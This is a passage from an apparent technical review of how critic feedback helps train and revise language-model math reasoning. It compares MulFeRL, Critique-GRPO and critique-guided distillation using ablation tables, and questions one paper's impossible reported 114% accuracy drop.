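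The quality of the critic matters too. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the generator, MulFeRL reached 68.4% with feedback from GPT-4o, 65.6% with feedback from an untrained copy of the generator, and 61.3% with feedback from a 1.7-billion-parameter critic. The last score is about the same as GRPO's, so the critic didn't need to be stronger than the generator to improve on GRPO, but the smallest critic didn't help. The generator also got extra attempts at failed problems in that run, which suggests that extra attempts alone don't produce the gain, although bad feedback may have cancelled out some of their benefit. With the weaker Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the generator, the same small critic still added 3.8 points over GRPO.

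### Changing only the critique

In MulFeRL, written feedback changes both the text the generator reads and the solutions it finds. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) removes the difference in solutions by setting them in advance. A student model answers a problem, and a larger teacher writes a critique and a refined answer. The student then trains to produce the refined answer from the problem, its own first answer and the critique. At test time it sees only the problem.

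The ablation used about 10,000 problems and varied only the critique, keeping the first and refined answers the same. Some student models trained with the critique written for their answer, some with a real critique from an unrelated problem, and some with the same generic text every time. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

| Critique during training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 |
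|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| From another problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| Generic text | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |

Relevant critiques did best on all three sets. Since every student learned the same target answers, this is good evidence that the content of critiques can affect what a model learns. The gains over generic text were modest, at between seven and eight problems on MATH-500, two on AMC23 and between one and two on AIME. GSM8K would probably not show a larger effect, because even the full method, trained on 100,000 problems, raised the student's accuracy there only from 85.3% to 85.7%.

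Critiques from other problems did worse than generic text, especially on AMC23. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues conclude that the student learns from a critique's content and that mismatched content misleads it. This control therefore adds wrong information as well as removing the right information, so generic text is the fairer baseline.

The researchers describe the benefit as the student internalising error correction. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. A relevant critique makes the refined answer easier to predict, and they found that conditioning on critiques made the training updates 27% smaller, which may disturb the student's existing abilities less. The teacher's critiques can mix explanations with hints, so the ablation doesn't show which part of a relevant critique helped.

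A second ablation removed the critique from the training prompt. The paper reports a relative drop of up to 114% on AMC23, but accuracy can't fall by more than 100%. The figure would fit a fall from 37.5% to 17.5% if the difference were divided by the lower score. In that case, training without critiques left the student below its original accuracy of 22.5%. Comparing against a control that training made worse exaggerates the value of critiques, so the ablation with generic text is more informative.

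### From training to inference

Critiques can be more useful in training than at inference because, during reinforcement learning, an answer key identifies the right revisions. A false critique then often wastes only computing time. At inference, the generator has no answer key, so a false critique can lead it to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Training can also use feedback that would be unavailable at inference. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the critic sees the correct answer and marks the faulty parts of a solution. The system keeps part of the solution and appends the feedback, which states the correct answer. However, *Bootstrapping Language and Numerical Feedback for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* warns that naively reusing text feedback in training can lead a generator to memorise leaked solutions.

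Direct evidence about inference requires giving feedback to trained generators. Li and colleagues gave the models from their main comparison one round of revision, changing only the feedback. They tested bare verdicts, full written feedback that describes the issue and how to fix it, and written feedback based on a reversed verdict. The table gives average accuracy on the eight tests over five runs.

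| Generator and training | No feedback | Bare verdict | Written, reversed verdict | Written, correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, GRPO | 39.6 | 41.4 | 37.7 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Critique-GRPO | 42.8 | 43.2 | 40.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, MulFeRL | 46.3 | 47.3 | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GRPO | 61.2 | 62.7 | 58.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Critique-GRPO | 63.7 | 63.9 | 60.9 | 67.1 |
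| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, MulFeRL | 68.4 | 69.1 | 66.2 | 72.1 |

Full written feedback beat bare verdicts by 2.1 to 4.4 points in every comparison, including for generators that had never trained with critiques. Much of this lead comes from one test, TheoremQA. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base trained with Critique-GRPO, full feedback led by 13 points on TheoremQA and by an average of 3.5 points across all eight tests. It also led on each of the other seven, by an average of 2.1 points. The feedback located the error, explained it and advised how to fix it, so the experiment can't show how much the explanation alone contributed.

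Training with MulFeRL may also teach a generator to use feedback. Written feedback raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base's score by 5.5 points after MulFeRL training, compared with 4.3 after GRPO training. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the gains were nearly equal, at 3.7 and 3.5 points.

These effects are small in terms of the gain formula. Assuming correct feedback turned no right answers into wrong ones, the generators repaired only about 7% to 12% of their wrong answers. With feedback based on reversed verdicts, they lost a net 3% to 6% of their right answers. Repair rates were high in Zhang and colleagues' experiment because the critic knew the answer and each problem allowed up to four revisions. These conditions make a critique much more likely to produce a solution worth training on.
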